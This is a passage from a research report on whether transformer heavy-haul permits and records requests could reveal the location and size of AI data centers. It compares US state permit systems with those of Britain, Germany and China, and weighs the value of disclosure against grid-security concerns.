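The usual alternative is a request under a state's public-records law. Pennsylvania gives an agency five business days to answer and allows up to 30 more days in some circumstances. In Texas, an agency that wants to withhold a record generally has ten business days to ask the state attorney general for a ruling, and the attorney general then has 45 business days to decide. A contested Texas request can therefore take about 11 weeks, and a transformer on a short single-trip permit would have arrived long before then. Agencies can also charge for copies and staff time.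 The standard Texas rates have long been $15 an hour for labor and $28.50 an hour for programming, so a narrow request should be affordable, but a custom search of a large database may not be.

Agencies generally have to release existing records but not create new ones, so the wording of the request matters. TxPROS already produces 13 standard reports, including one that identifies the permit holder and vehicle and another that gives the route. A request for those two reports, limited to one year of super-heavy permits, would cover about 1,000 permits and would probably be quicker and cheaper than a request for every document that mentions a transformer.

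Some states can refuse records requests from people who live elsewhere. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, gives only its own citizens and certain news media the right to see its public records. The US Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). An out-of-state researcher might need a Virginian to make the request.

Officials have ruled both for and against releasing comparable records. In 2014 the Texas attorney general's office decided that a state agency could withhold lists of hazardous chemicals at particular sites under a homeland security law. A year later, a Maryland judge ruled against Norfolk Southern and CSX, two railroads that wanted to stop the state from releasing reports about crude oil trains to news organizations. A transformer permit partly resembles both kinds of record, because it describes a temporary movement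 and also points to a permanent site, and neither ruling settles whether a state would release one.

### Public roads and grid security

One argument for making permit records public is that these loads use public roads and wear them out. Inoue and colleagues did their study because the extra maintenance may cost Texas more than its permit fees bring in. Nobody outside the agency can check whether the fees cover that maintenance without permit data. Residents, such as the owner of the auto shop in Bradenville, also have an interest in whether officials approved a sensible route.

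The case for secrecy is that transformers are attractive targets and hard to replace. In April 2013, attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. A new large power transformer can take years to arrive, so a utility has good reason not to reveal which sites have just received one or where it keeps its spares.

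Several exemptions could apply to a permit file, but their wording fits some papers better than others:

- **Federal law** protects "critical electric infrastructure information," even from requests under state law. The information must have come from or gone to a federal agency, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission or the Department of Energy must have designated it. An ordinary application to a state permit office would usually meet neither condition. The commission's older category of protected energy information also excludes material that simply gives a facility's general location.
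- **Pennsylvania** exempts records that would be reasonably likely to endanger the physical security of a public utility or other infrastructure. It specifically mentions infrastructure records that create a vulnerability by disclosing the location of critical systems. A utility could make a serious argument that this covers a route to a substation.
- **Texas** protects the technical details of particular vulnerabilities of critical infrastructure to terrorism. That seems a better fit for a bridge analysis or a substation's security plan than for a list of highways.
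- **Trade-secret exemptions** exist in many states. A carrier might use one to protect a customer's name, a price or an unusual trailer design, though probably not the public road it used.

An agency could release a permit record with the manufacturer's letter and the bridge calculations blacked out but the weight, dates and route left visible. Those details might be enough for a monitor.

The security argument is strongest before and during the move, when an attacker could learn from the permit where a nearly irreplaceable machine will travel at walking pace or stand overnight beside a highway. Once the transformer is in its yard, the old permit is much less useful to an attacker, because anyone can see the substation from the road or on satellite images, and volunteers mark many substations on public maps.

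A complete collection of old permits might show which substations had received the same model of transformer, or where a utility had stored its only spare. No single photograph would reveal that. A utility could reasonably object to releasing the whole database even if each permit in it looked harmless.

A rule that released permits a few months after each move would deal with the most immediate danger. But outside monitors would lose any early warning and could use the records only to confirm sites that other evidence had already suggested. A government monitor with legal access could still see the application before the trailer left.

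## Would a data center's transformers show up, and what would a delivery prove?

Nearly every transformer that connects a large AI data center to the grid is heavy enough to need an individually reviewed permit. But wind farms, power plants and ordinary substations use very similar transformers. Outsiders can also usually learn about a data center long before its transformers arrive.

### Transformers at real data centers

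Utilities and manufacturers publish capacities more often than shipping weights, so an outsider has to estimate most of the weights. Two of Changzhou Sieyuan Toshiba Transformer's grid models give a starting point, since the 40 MVA model weighs 54 tons for transport and the 200 MVA model 162 tons. A simple curve through those two points is

weight in tons = 54 × (capacity in MVA ÷ 40)^0.68

The curve comes within about 12 percent of the weights given earlier for the furnace transformer, ABB's 250 MVA unit and the Texas data center unit. It is slightly less accurate for a 160 MVA transformer for a London substation. Transformer Technology's *110-Ton Siemens Energy Transformer Completes Complex Journey to London Docklands* (2026) gives 110 tonnes, or 121 tons, while the curve gives 139 tons.

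Data center transformers vary widely in size. Virginia Transformer's *August 2026* (2026) describes a 200.4 MVA unit for a data center in Plano, Illinois. The company's *Data Center Power Distribution Deployment for Grid Stability* (2025) describes one for a Missouri substation with a base capacity of 60 MVA, or 120 MVA with extra cooling. It would not count as a large power transformer on a list that used base capacities. In Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's data center industry, Dominion Energy (2022) proposed a substation called Nimbus with two 84 MVA transformers. The 88-ton units that flew from Poland to Chicago were also for a data center, according to Hitachi Energy's *From Europe's factories to the world's digital backbone* (2026).

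The largest case is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. *Abilene Data Center Development*, by Mortenson, the contractor that built the campus's substations, describes a 1-gigawatt substation with five main transformers. It does not give their capacity, but one is a spare, so the other four presumably have to carry the full gigawatt, at least 250 MVA each.

The table estimates the loaded vehicle's weight as 1.6 to 2.2 times the transformer's weight, the range in the moves described earlier. Weights marked "Published" don't come from the curve.

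| Site | Transformers reported | Top capacity of each | Voltage | Transport weight | Loaded vehicle, pounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 5 | At least 250 MVA | 345 kV (high side) | 190 tons | 600,000–825,000 | Mortenson |
| Undisclosed site, Texas | 4 | 225 MVA | 138 kV (high side) | 185 tons (published) | 590,000–815,000 | Transformer Technology |
| Plano, Illinois | 1 | 200.4 MVA | Not given | 160 tons | 515,000–710,000 | Virginia Transformer |
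| Missouri | 1 | 120 MVA | 161/13.8 kV | 115 tons | 365,000–500,000 | Virginia Transformer |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 2 | 84 MVA | 230/34.5 kV | 90 tons | 285,000–395,000 | Dominion Energy |
| Undisclosed site, via Chicago | 2 | Not given | Not given | Over 88 tons (published) | 280,000–390,000 | Hitachi Energy |
| West Jordan, Utah | 1 | 63 MVA | 138/24.9 kV | 75 tons | 235,000–325,000 | Virginia Transformer |

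On a trailer, every transformer except the Utah one would probably exceed 254,300 pounds, the usual superload threshold in Texas. The Utah transformer might not, but it would still be a superload in Washington or Pennsylvania.

The undisclosed Texas site also stands out because its four transformers are identical. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (2026), a presentation by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. At that average, at least 70 percent of designs must be built only once. Four transformers of the same design suggest a buyer that needs a lot of power in one place, though not necessarily for computing.

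### A 300-megawatt example

A site that uses 300 megawatts needs slightly more than 300 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of transformer capacity, because some of the current flows back and forth without delivering energy. The power factor is the ratio of megawatts to MVA. At a typical power factor of 0.95, the site needs 300 ÷ 0.95, or about 316 MVA.

If the owner wants to keep the whole site running when one transformer fails, the site needs either four 100 MVA units plus a spare or two 300 MVA units plus a spare. Three 100 MVA units or a single 300 MVA unit would fall 16 MVA short of the load.

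| | 100 MVA units | 300 MVA units |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, including the spare | 5 | 3 |
| Installed capacity | 500 MVA | 900 MVA |
| Capacity with one out of service | 400 MVA | 600 MVA |
| Estimated transport weight of each | 100 tons | 210 tons |
| Total transport weight | 500 tons | 640 tons |
| Each loaded vehicle, pounds | 320,000–445,000 | 680,000–935,000 |

The 210-ton estimate may be too high, since the Department of Energy lists a three-phase 300 MVA transformer at 185 tons. Either way, all eight moves would be superloads. The three heavier moves would each need more bridge work and attract more attention, but five moves give an observer more chances. An observer with a 30 percent chance of noticing any one move would have an 83 percent chance of noticing at least one of the five and a 66 percent chance of noticing at least one of the three. This assumes the chances are independent,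 but the transformers would probably all take the same last few miles of road, so someone who found out about one would be more likely to find out about the rest.

The deliveries would also make the 300-megawatt site look bigger than it is. Multiplying the combined capacity of all five smaller units by 0.95 would give 475 megawatts, or 380 after allowing for a spare. The three larger units would give 855 megawatts, or 570 after allowing for a spare. Small changes in demand can also change the number of transformers needed. A 285-megawatt site would need exactly 300 MVA, so it could manage with one fewer transformer of either size.

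The same calculation for the undisclosed Texas site gives about 640 megawatts if one of the four transformers is a spare and 855 if none is. More transformers may follow, since the announcement didn't say the fourth was the last.

Even an accurate capacity figure is a poor guide to how much power a site uses at first. PJM's *Dominion Local Plan* (2026) includes a substation called Aphrodite in Prince William County, Virginia, for a data center complex that should eventually draw more than 100 megawatts. Demand would start at 10.8 megawatts and reach 92.1 in 2029.

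### Large sites with few deliveries

A 300-megawatt data center might not need any transformers that meet the Department of Energy's definition of a large power transformer. Four 84 MVA units, the size planned for Nimbus, would provide 336 MVA, with a fifth as the spare. That is the same number of transformers as in the 100 MVA plan. The 84 MVA units would still be superloads in most states, so a monitor should search by vehicle weight rather than capacity. A cutoff of 300,000 pounds could miss some of them.

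On-site generation can postpone the need for large transformers. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, ordered 10 gas turbines in December 2024, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Each turbine can produce about 34 megawatts, and generators of that size can feed a campus at medium voltage without first raising the power to transmission voltage. Another company, VoltaGrid, applied to generate power for a data center near Abilene with internal combustion engines, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. But data centers with their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers.

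**An existing substation** can power the first buildings. Mortenson started work on a 200-megawatt substation at Abilene in May 2022 and expanded it in late 2024, partly by moving in a transformer from a nearby substation. That move left no factory order or import record. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first AI building was fully operational by about September 26, 2025, with the computing power of 127,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By that estimate, the campus ran AI chips on a large scale for about 12 weeks before the first transformer at its new 1-gigawatt substation went into service on December 19.

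**Some of a data center's transformers may go to other towns.** The transmission company ATC proposed five new substations across four counties to serve a data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to Insight on Business' *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project* lists only one of them in Port Washington itself. Some of the substations may just switch lines and need no large transformer. But if a transformer went to the substation in Osceola, in Fond du Lac County, an observer there would have little reason to connect it with a data center two counties away.

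Other sites could receive many transformers. The Center Square reports that Meta plans to build six substations of its own for its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. These would be in addition to Smalling, a 55-acre substation that the local utility announced when it broke ground (Entergy, 2025).

### What the seven Wyoming transformers were for

A monitor might hope to find a group like the seven 335-ton transformers that crossed Wyoming in 2024. *Moving 335-Ton Electrical Transformers on Public Roads Is a Big Job* (Gilboy, 2024) reports that the moves took place between May and September 12, over a route of about 80 miles. The trailer had 28 axles, and with extra trucks on the steep parts the convoy weighed more than 1.5 million pounds. Neither Gilboy nor the carrier, Omega Morgan, names the customer or says what the transformers were for.

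The local news outlet Bigfoot 99 (2024) reported that a manager from the utility PacifiCorp thanked the county's road superintendent at an October commissioners' meeting for helping get the seven transformers to the Aeolus substation. PacifiCorp was finishing Gateway South, a 416-mile transmission line that runs from the wind farms around Medicine Bow to Utah. The transformers were for the grid and wind power, not for a data center.

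The moves did not indicate a new substation either. MYR Group's *Aeolus and Anticline Substation Construction and Jim Bridger Substation Expansion* shows that a subsidiary of the construction company had built Aeolus in 2020, also for wind power. The moves also gave no early notice of the new line, Gateway South. Wyoming's regulators had approved it in May 2022, two years before the first transformer crossed the state, and PacifiCorp expected it to be operating by late 2024 (WyoFile's *Greenlit powerlines portend Wyoming wind energy boom*).

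Omega Morgan gives the destination as Medicine Bow, but Aeolus is about 20 miles northeast of the town. Omega Morgan also gives the weight of each transformer as about 670,000 pounds, while Bigfoot 99 gives 900,000. Both weights may be right, with the lower one being the shipping weight and the higher one the full weight. The lower figure is 74 percent of the higher, and the furnace transformer also shipped at about three quarters of its full weight.

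By mid-October three of the transformers were running, and PacifiCorp expected the other four to start in November. A total of seven would fit two sets of three single-phase transformers and a spare, though none of the accounts confirms this. PacifiCorp had also ordered three more spares for Aeolus. If those are the same size, three more enormous loads will travel through Wyoming without adding any working capacity.

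### Other buyers of the same machines

A solar farm can need almost the same transformer deliveries as the 300-megawatt data center. Mortenson's *Highlander 500kV Solar Substation* describes a project with three 295 MVA transformers, compared with three 300 MVA units in the data center example. The solar project's transformers raise the voltage instead of lowering it, but someone watching from the roadside can't see that difference.

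Battery projects use equipment similar to a data center's. Mortenson's *Jaguar Energy Storage Project* involved two substations that connect 34.5 kV cables to the 345 kV grid, voltages that would also suit a large data center.

Some deliveries are only a precaution. The Omaha utility OPPD told residents in its *January 2026 Update* (2026) that a backup step-up transformer would arrive at a gas-fired power plant overnight on February 1. The plant was getting three new 225-megawatt generators, so an observer could have correctly guessed that new capacity was coming while mistaking the reason for this delivery.

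A transformer can also move between two existing substations. In August, National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, announced a 142-mile move of this kind.

Sometimes a data center is only part of the reason for a transformer delivery. National Grid's *Supergrid transformers travel road and river* reports that one transformer would strengthen the network in west London before a new data center connected. In the American Southwest, Mortenson is building wind, solar and battery facilities with five substations to support a large data center (Mortenson's *Gigawatt-Scale Renewable Energy Generation and Storage Facility*). Any large transformers there would be installed because of the data center, but they could be many miles from it.

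Knowing who owns a transformer may not show whether it is for a data center. WHIO reported that a 629,436-pound superload in Warren County, Ohio, was a transformer for Duke Energy, but did not give its purpose. If the weight includes the trailer, as the 201-foot length almost certainly does, the transformer probably weighed between 143 and 197 tons, which corresponds on the curve to a capacity of about 170 to 270 MVA. A transformer of that size could serve a data center, but Duke supplies power to the public and has many other uses for one.

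### From a sighting to a probability

A short calculation shows how much a suggestive detail should change a monitor's estimate of the chance that a delivery is for a data center. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the share of large transformer deliveries that go to data centers.

Suppose 10 percent of deliveries serve data centers. A certain feature, such as several similar transformers going to one site within a few months, appears in 80 percent of those deliveries and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 deliveries, 10 are for data centers and 8 of them have the feature. Of the other 90, 18 have it. A delivery with the feature therefore has this chance of serving a data center:

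8 ÷ (8 + 18) = 31 percent

The feature has tripled the chance, but the delivery is still more likely to be for something else. The chance depends heavily on the starting share. If that share were 5 percent instead of 10, the chance would be 17 percent, and if it were 20 percent, the chance would be 50 percent.

A feature that is rare among other deliveries helps much more. Suppose 80 percent of data center deliveries, but only 2 percent of others, go to a site beside a huge new building with rows of backup generators. If the transformer goes to such a site, the chance that it is for a data center rises to 82 percent. But the monitor would see the building and generators in a satellite image, and could have reached the same conclusion without seeing the transformer.

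### Where the move falls in a project

The table puts the main events on one timeline, counting back from the day the first new transformer goes into service. It combines several projects because none of them has public dates for every step. The interval between delivery and service comes from Wyoming, where the last transformers needed about two months, and Kansas, where the battery factory's transformer arrived in February 2025 for a substation due to open by August.

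| Event | Months before service | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer order | 42–54, at the longest recent waits | Usually nothing |
| Grid filing | 27–63 | County or site, expected load, often the type of customer |
| Land purchase | Before clearing, so more than 18 at Abilene | County deed, sometimes in the name of an unfamiliar company |
| Land clearing | 18 at Abilene | Satellite images |
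| Air permit application | 11 at Abilene | Address, generators, purpose |
| Start of substation construction | 9 at Abilene | Satellite images |
| Application to move the transformer | 5–10 | Permit file, if the state releases it |
| Delivery | 2–6 | Notices and sightings |

A developer that wants new transformers on time often has to order them before clearing the land, because delivery can take longer than building the data center. In January 2026 the head of Hitachi Energy said that customers were still waiting up to 40 months for transformers (S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand*, 2026). Energy Central's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

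A transformer order may not point to any site. Energy Central reports that developers pay heavy premiums to reserve factory slots before they have a specific project. ComEd, a utility in northern Illinois, stocks equipment for standard 138 and 345 kV customer substations, according to Site Selection. As more utilities do this, identical transformers will become more common, and a run of them will be weaker evidence about the buyer.

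Grid filings are much better evidence. In October 2025, PJM's *Dominion Supplemental* (2025) listed a proposed substation called Sky Lark for a 202-megawatt data center campus in Prince William County, with service expected by the end of 2030. The name, county, size and purpose were therefore public more than five years ahead. The purpose isn't always so clear. The same document describes the customer for a 100-megawatt substation in Goochland County only as an "industrial load." Filings can also stay open for more than a year. Dominion Energy applied in February 2025 to build power lines around Culpeper, Virginia, and received approval in March 2026.

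Air permits can reveal a site's purpose before any transformer arrives. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, public filings included details that a haulage permit would not have contained. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*, the air permit application gave the campus's address and stated that gas turbines would power "data centers and computing." Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants* later used the permits to count 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators. A presentation that the campus's power developer, Lancium, filed with the Texas utility regulator gave the total as 1,200 megawatts, served by several substations and a 360-megawatt gas plant.

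### How trackers find and size data centers

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news, social media and other databases. If it knows only the county, it searches satellite images for cleared land and familiar buildings. Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation help it distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. It then checks the site against permits and company documents. Its published methodology does not mention haulage permits or transformer moves.

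Epoch estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much computing a building can support. Epoch estimates that its figure for IT power, the power that reaches the computers, is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

A monitor can also estimate a site's power from the capacity of its transformers. The four units at the undisclosed Texas site imply 640 to 855 megawatts for the whole facility. Dividing by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads, as Epoch does, leaves roughly 460 to 710 megawatts for the computers. That range is narrower than Epoch's, but it assumes that the monitor knows each transformer's exact capacity and that no more are coming, and is unsure only whether one of the four is a spare. A monitor who knew only the gross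 weight on the permit would have a far worse estimate.

Satellites and transformer moves also miss many of the same sites, because both work least well for small ones. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries might enforce an international agreement on AI. A 10-megawatt site needs only about 11 MVA, and a single transformer would not reach 100 MVA until the site used about 95 megawatts.

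In December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the missing capacity is in large facilities, especially outside the US, but Epoch warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Some Amazon buildings also lack obvious cooling equipment outside. A transformer delivery might help with those, because a grid connection is harder to hide than cooling equipment. Other trackers may have found more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its data privately.

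### What a delivery would add

A delivery would rarely be the first sign of a large data center in the US. The application to move the transformer comes at about the time substation construction becomes visible, and long after most grid filings. The application could give earlier warning where those filings are vague or not public, but only to someone who can see applications while they are pending.

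Deliveries are more useful for judging whether a known project is going ahead. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity to come online, as Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Plans for another 600 megawatts at Abilene fell through, and that expansion alone would have needed new substations and large transformers or a substantial on-site power plant, according to Argus Media. Wisconsin regulators sent back ATC's application for Port Washington. A filing costs little compared with a transformer that took years to arrive, so a delivery is much stronger evidence that somebody intends to use the power. It is weaker evidence of who will use the power, because a utility can send the transformer to another customer.

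The capacity estimate is most useful before the cooling equipment goes in. On January 15, 2026, Epoch judged that the 1-gigawatt substation at Abilene was close to completion, while most of the later buildings had few or no chillers. The substation was therefore a better guide to the campus's final size than the cooling. But Epoch could see that from satellite images, so delivery records would have added only each transformer's weight or capacity.

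Deliveries can also help date the power supply, usually to within a few months, but the computers may come much later. Mortenson had the whole Abilene substation in service by March 10, 2026, but Epoch estimates that the last two of the eight buildings did not start operating until about November.

The Abilene deliveries would also have been easy to miscount. Three of the five transformers were temporary because the permanent ones were not ready, and Mortenson expected to finish replacing them by October 2026. An observer who recorded every arrival would have counted eight transformers for a substation designed for five. Eight transformers at 250 MVA each would suggest a site of almost two gigawatts, about twice what the substation can supply.

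## How do other countries permit and publish such moves?

In the US, each state on a transformer's route issues its own permit, and only the last state's permit points to the site. Germany and China issue one permit for the whole journey, and Britain has an online system that lets carriers notify everyone responsible for the route. These records should be more useful than American permits, but in Britain and Germany mostly only officials can open them. China's rules call for agencies to publish permits within days, although it is unclear how often they do so for heavy loads.

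| Country | Who decides | Weight threshold, loaded vehicle | What the file gives | Who can see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Each state on the route | 132,000–254,300 pounds for a superload, in six states | Vehicle, dates, route within that state | Varies by state | Often weeks or months |
| Britain | National Highways, for the heaviest loads | 150 tonnes (331,000 pounds) | Load, vehicle, route, dates | Police and bridge owners; others by request | Days before the move; up to 20 working days for a request |
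| Germany | One authority, after consulting others | 40 tonnes (88,000 pounds), for any heavy indivisible load | Load, vehicle, route, dates | Registered users; others by request | While the case is open; about a month for a request |
| China | The province where the journey starts, with the others on the route | 100 tonnes (220,000 pounds) for the strictest class | Cargo, vehicle, start, end, route, times | Anyone, in principle | Within 7 working days of the decision |
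| India | The road ministry, for national highways | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly anyone | Unclear |

The evidence for Britain includes actual transformer moves. The evidence for Germany, China and India is almost entirely official rules and guides, which may differ from practice.

### Britain: notice for most loads, permission for the heaviest

Most heavy loads in Britain need notice rather than a permit. Carriers must tell the police and the owners of bridges and other structures on the route about a planned move, according to *Advice for authorities* from National Highways, the government company that runs England's main roads. The police are entitled to two clear working days' notice, and road and bridge authorities to five if the loaded vehicle weighs more than 80 tonnes (88 tons).

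Above 150 tonnes (165 tons), the carrier needs a special order, which National Highways issues on the government's behalf. Loads more than 6.1 meters wide or 30 meters long need one too. Carriers should apply about ten weeks ahead and must still give the usual notice afterwards.

If the American ratios of loaded weight to cargo weight (1.6 to 2.2) apply in Britain, the British threshold corresponds to a cargo of about 75 to 103 tons, so almost every large power transformer moved by road should need a special order. The 110-tonne transformer that went to London Docklands would have weighed 176 to 242 tonnes with its vehicle. Texas's usual threshold covers cargo as light as 58 tons, so a list of British special orders should contain fewer irrelevant loads, apart from those listed only because of their size.

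Special orders also come under a government policy that the largest loads should travel by sea or river where practical. National Highways can object to a long road journey if the carrier could land the load closer to the site. National Grid has described moving its largest transformers by both road and river. The policy shortens the road leg, so fewer people have a chance to see the transformer, but it also makes the port or river berth a better clue to the site than an American port would be.

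Carriers can send their notices through an online system called ESDAL (Electronic Service Delivery for Abnormal Loads). Police officers and structure owners, including local councils and railways, can register to see incoming notices, maps of the proposed routes and any structures that might cause a problem. Registration takes two or three working days. Quite a few people outside the central government can therefore learn about a move before it happens, but journalists and researchers who aren't responsible for a structure cannot register.

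Outsiders can make a freedom-of-information request to National Highways, a council or a police force, which normally has 20 working days to answer. That is longer than the notice period, so the answer would probably come after the move unless the requester already knew about the special order application. A public body could also refuse the request on security or commercial grounds.

In practice the public is more likely to hear about a move from the company involved, as it did when National Grid moved a transformer 142 miles.

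Britain also publishes some import data that the US does not. The tax authority lists importers' names and addresses by type of goods, and oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA have their own customs code. The list could show that a company had imported a large transformer in a particular month, but not the transformer's weight or where it went. The importer may also be a manufacturer's British subsidiary.

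### Germany: one system and about 2,100 authorities

Germany's 16 states and its federal government share an online system called VEMAGS, short for the German for "procedure management for large and heavy transports," so a transformer crossing several states avoids the repetition it would face in the US. *Nutzerinformationen für die Antragserfassung und Änderung* (2025), a guide for applicants published by Hesse's road agency, Hessen Mobil, explains that all the states must follow a uniform procedure, which is meant to keep processing times reasonable and protect roads and bridges.

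The carrier applies to one authority, which uses the system to consult the others along the route and then issues a decision for the whole trip. A vehicle with an indivisible load needs an exemption if its total weight exceeds 40 tonnes, according to *Genehmigungsverfahren für Großraum- und Schwertransporte im Land Brandenburg* (2025), a presentation by another state road agency, Landesbetrieb Straßenwesen Brandenburg. That threshold is only slightly above the American limit of 80,000 pounds, so it does not distinguish transformers from excavators. The presentation reports a total of more than 5 million applications, from over 34,000 applicants across Europe, and 2,100 authorities.

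The town of Gerlingen, near Stuttgart, tells applicants to expect a permit to take about two weeks, though one for a transformer that needs bridge calculations would presumably take longer. If a move needs further orders for the use of federal or state roads, Brandenburg asks applicants to apply for them four weeks before the trip if possible.

Germany has so many permit authorities that an outsider will find it hard to know which one has a given permit. *Genehmigungsverfahren Großraum- und Schwertransport gemäß VwV-StVO zu § 29 Absatz 3 StVO* (2025), from Rhineland-Palatinate's transport ministry (MWVLW), counts 44 in that state alone: 24 rural districts, 12 independent cities and 8 other large towns. A German carrier can apply where the journey starts or where it has its head office or a registered branch. A foreign carrier applies where it will first use the permit.

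None of these is the destination. Suppose a company based in Mainz hauls a transformer from a river port in Bavaria to a data center near Frankfurt, Germany's main data center hub. The authority in Mainz could issue the permit. It would probably consult the authority responsible for the roads around the site, which might then have a copy of the route but could truthfully answer a request for "permits issued" by saying it had none.

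VEMAGS makes the process more transparent mainly to the people who take part in it. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 2 Verfahrenszweck*, the section of the Bavarian text on the system's purpose, allows registered and approved users to follow a case's progress. Even the applicant cannot see which official is handling it. The system also produces statistics on how many consultations, completed cases, open cases and refusals each authority has. These could show a sudden increase in activity in a rural district, but wind turbines would be a more likely cause than transformers.

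Everyone else must use freedom-of-information law, which differs from state to state. Federal agencies should normally answer within a month. Bavaria requires people requesting official files to show a legitimate interest, and a wish to find new data centers might not qualify. The carrier's home state can issue the permit, so the rules that apply may depend on which company got the contract.

### China: one permit from the factory to the site

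Until 2016, a Chinese carrier applied on paper to each province in turn, much as an American carrier deals with each state. The Ministry of Transport's *Pilot Plan for Joint Permits for Cross-Province Transport of Large Cargo* replaced this with a single online application. Seven provinces and municipalities were to test the system by the end of September 2016, and the rest of the country was to join by the end of the year.

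The Ministry of Transport's *Provisions on the Administration of Over-Limit Transport Vehicles on Highways* (2021) set the current national rules. A vehicle needs a permit if it is over 4 meters high, 2.55 meters wide or 18.1 meters long, or if it exceeds a weight limit that rises with the number of axles, up to 49 tonnes (54 tons). The strictest class starts at 100 tonnes, 4.5 meters high, 3.75 meters wide or 28 meters long.

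Take the 200 MVA transformer from Changzhou described earlier. It weighs 162 tons, or 147 tonnes, for transport, so with its vehicle it would weigh roughly 235 to 325 tonnes. Changzhou is in Jiangsu province, on the east coast. If a carrier took the transformer by road to a data center in Inner Mongolia, the permit process would go like this:

1. The carrier applies to Jiangsu. The form asks for the cargo's name, size and weight, the vehicle's axles and tires, the start and end of the journey, the route and the travel times. Since the load is in the strictest class, the carrier also submits an outline drawing and an escort plan.
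2. Within two working days, Jiangsu sends the application to every other province on the route. It also checks the measurements and asks the traffic police for their opinion.
3. Each of the other provinces has 15 working days to decide on its own stretch. Officials may survey the road. If a bridge is too weak, the carrier pays to strengthen it, preferably with something temporary, and may have to build a temporary bridge or road if that is not enough.
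4. Jiangsu issues one permit that fixes the route, the times and the speed. The whole process should take no more than 20 working days, not counting any work on bridges.
5. The carrier keeps the permit in the vehicle. If the cargo does not match it, the trip counts as illegal. A carrier that gave false information cannot apply again for a year.

The Pennsylvania turbine blade with a permit for a "paper machine roll" would have broken that last rule.

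The single file gives both ends of the journey, which an American researcher would have to piece together from several states. But the file may be held far from the new substation, because the first province on the route issues the permit. A researcher looking for new substations in Inner Mongolia would therefore do better to search permits from Jiangsu and the other provinces with large transformer factories. Likewise, for trips between cities within Guangdong, the city where the trip starts handles the application, according to the province's transport department.

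Counts by province therefore don't necessarily show where the most new substations are. Henan's transport department (2024) reported that the province had handled more cross-province cases than any other for three years in a row, but that may partly reflect Henan's location in the middle of the country and its large makers of electrical equipment.

Counting permits could also miss transformers. A carrier can get one permit for up to six months if a vehicle makes several trips on a fixed route with the same kind of cargo, loaded in the same way, and no bridge needs strengthening. Five identical transformers for one data center might share a single permit.

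The rules require officials to refuse a permit if the average load on a hydraulic platform trailer is over 18 tonnes per axle line, meaning a row of two axles and eight tires. A roadside observer can therefore count the lines to work out the most that the trailer and cargo can legally weigh together, which is 252 tonnes for 14 lines. The 2018 convoy in Washington State weighed 429 tonnes on what were probably 24 rows of axles, and 24 lines would allow 432 tonnes, so the limit seems close to what heavy haulers use anyway.

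Chinese officials can learn about a transformer well before anyone applies for a permit. The ministry tells road agencies to stay in touch with heavy-equipment makers and carriers and to find out their production and transport plans. In Zhejiang province, the transport department's draft *Implementation Plan for Further Strengthening the Management of Large-Cargo Transport* (2022) would have had officials keep separate lists of major equipment manufacturers, major construction projects and the main carriers. Comparing the lists might show which project a transformer was for.

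The records are also becoming easier for officials to search. Shanghai plans to automate much of its approval process by the end of 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Transportation Commission's *Implementation Plan for "Intelligent Approval" of Large-Cargo Transport Permits* (2026) calls for a database that combines the routes of past heavy moves with bridge calculations, roadworks and police restrictions. The database is meant to speed up route selection, but officials could also use it to list every heavy load that had gone to a particular district.

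### Does China publish the permits?

On paper, China should make permits for these moves public. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Administrative Licensing Law* (2019) requires agencies to publish any decision to grant a license, a term that covers these permits, and gives the public the right to consult it. There are exceptions for state secrets, trade secrets and personal privacy. The State Council's *Regulations on Open Government Information* (2019) make disclosure the default.

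In a separate set of rules, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, told other agencies in 2015 to post licenses and penalties online within seven working days of the decision and to share them with a national website called Credit China (*Notice on Publicizing Credit Information such as Administrative Licenses and Penalties*, 2015). The commission's follow-up, *Notice on Further Standardizing the Publication of Credit Information such as Administrative Licenses and Penalties* (2016), specifies that agencies should post every license granted to a company unless an exception applies.

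The follow-up also has a rule for licenses that can be used only once. After the company uses one, the agency is supposed to change the expiry date to the day of use and post the entry again. If agencies do this for heavy-haul permits, the entry would give the actual day of the move, which American permits rarely do. Agencies may not do this, because a heavy-haul permit already has travel dates. The commission has revised the system since 2016, so the details may have changed.

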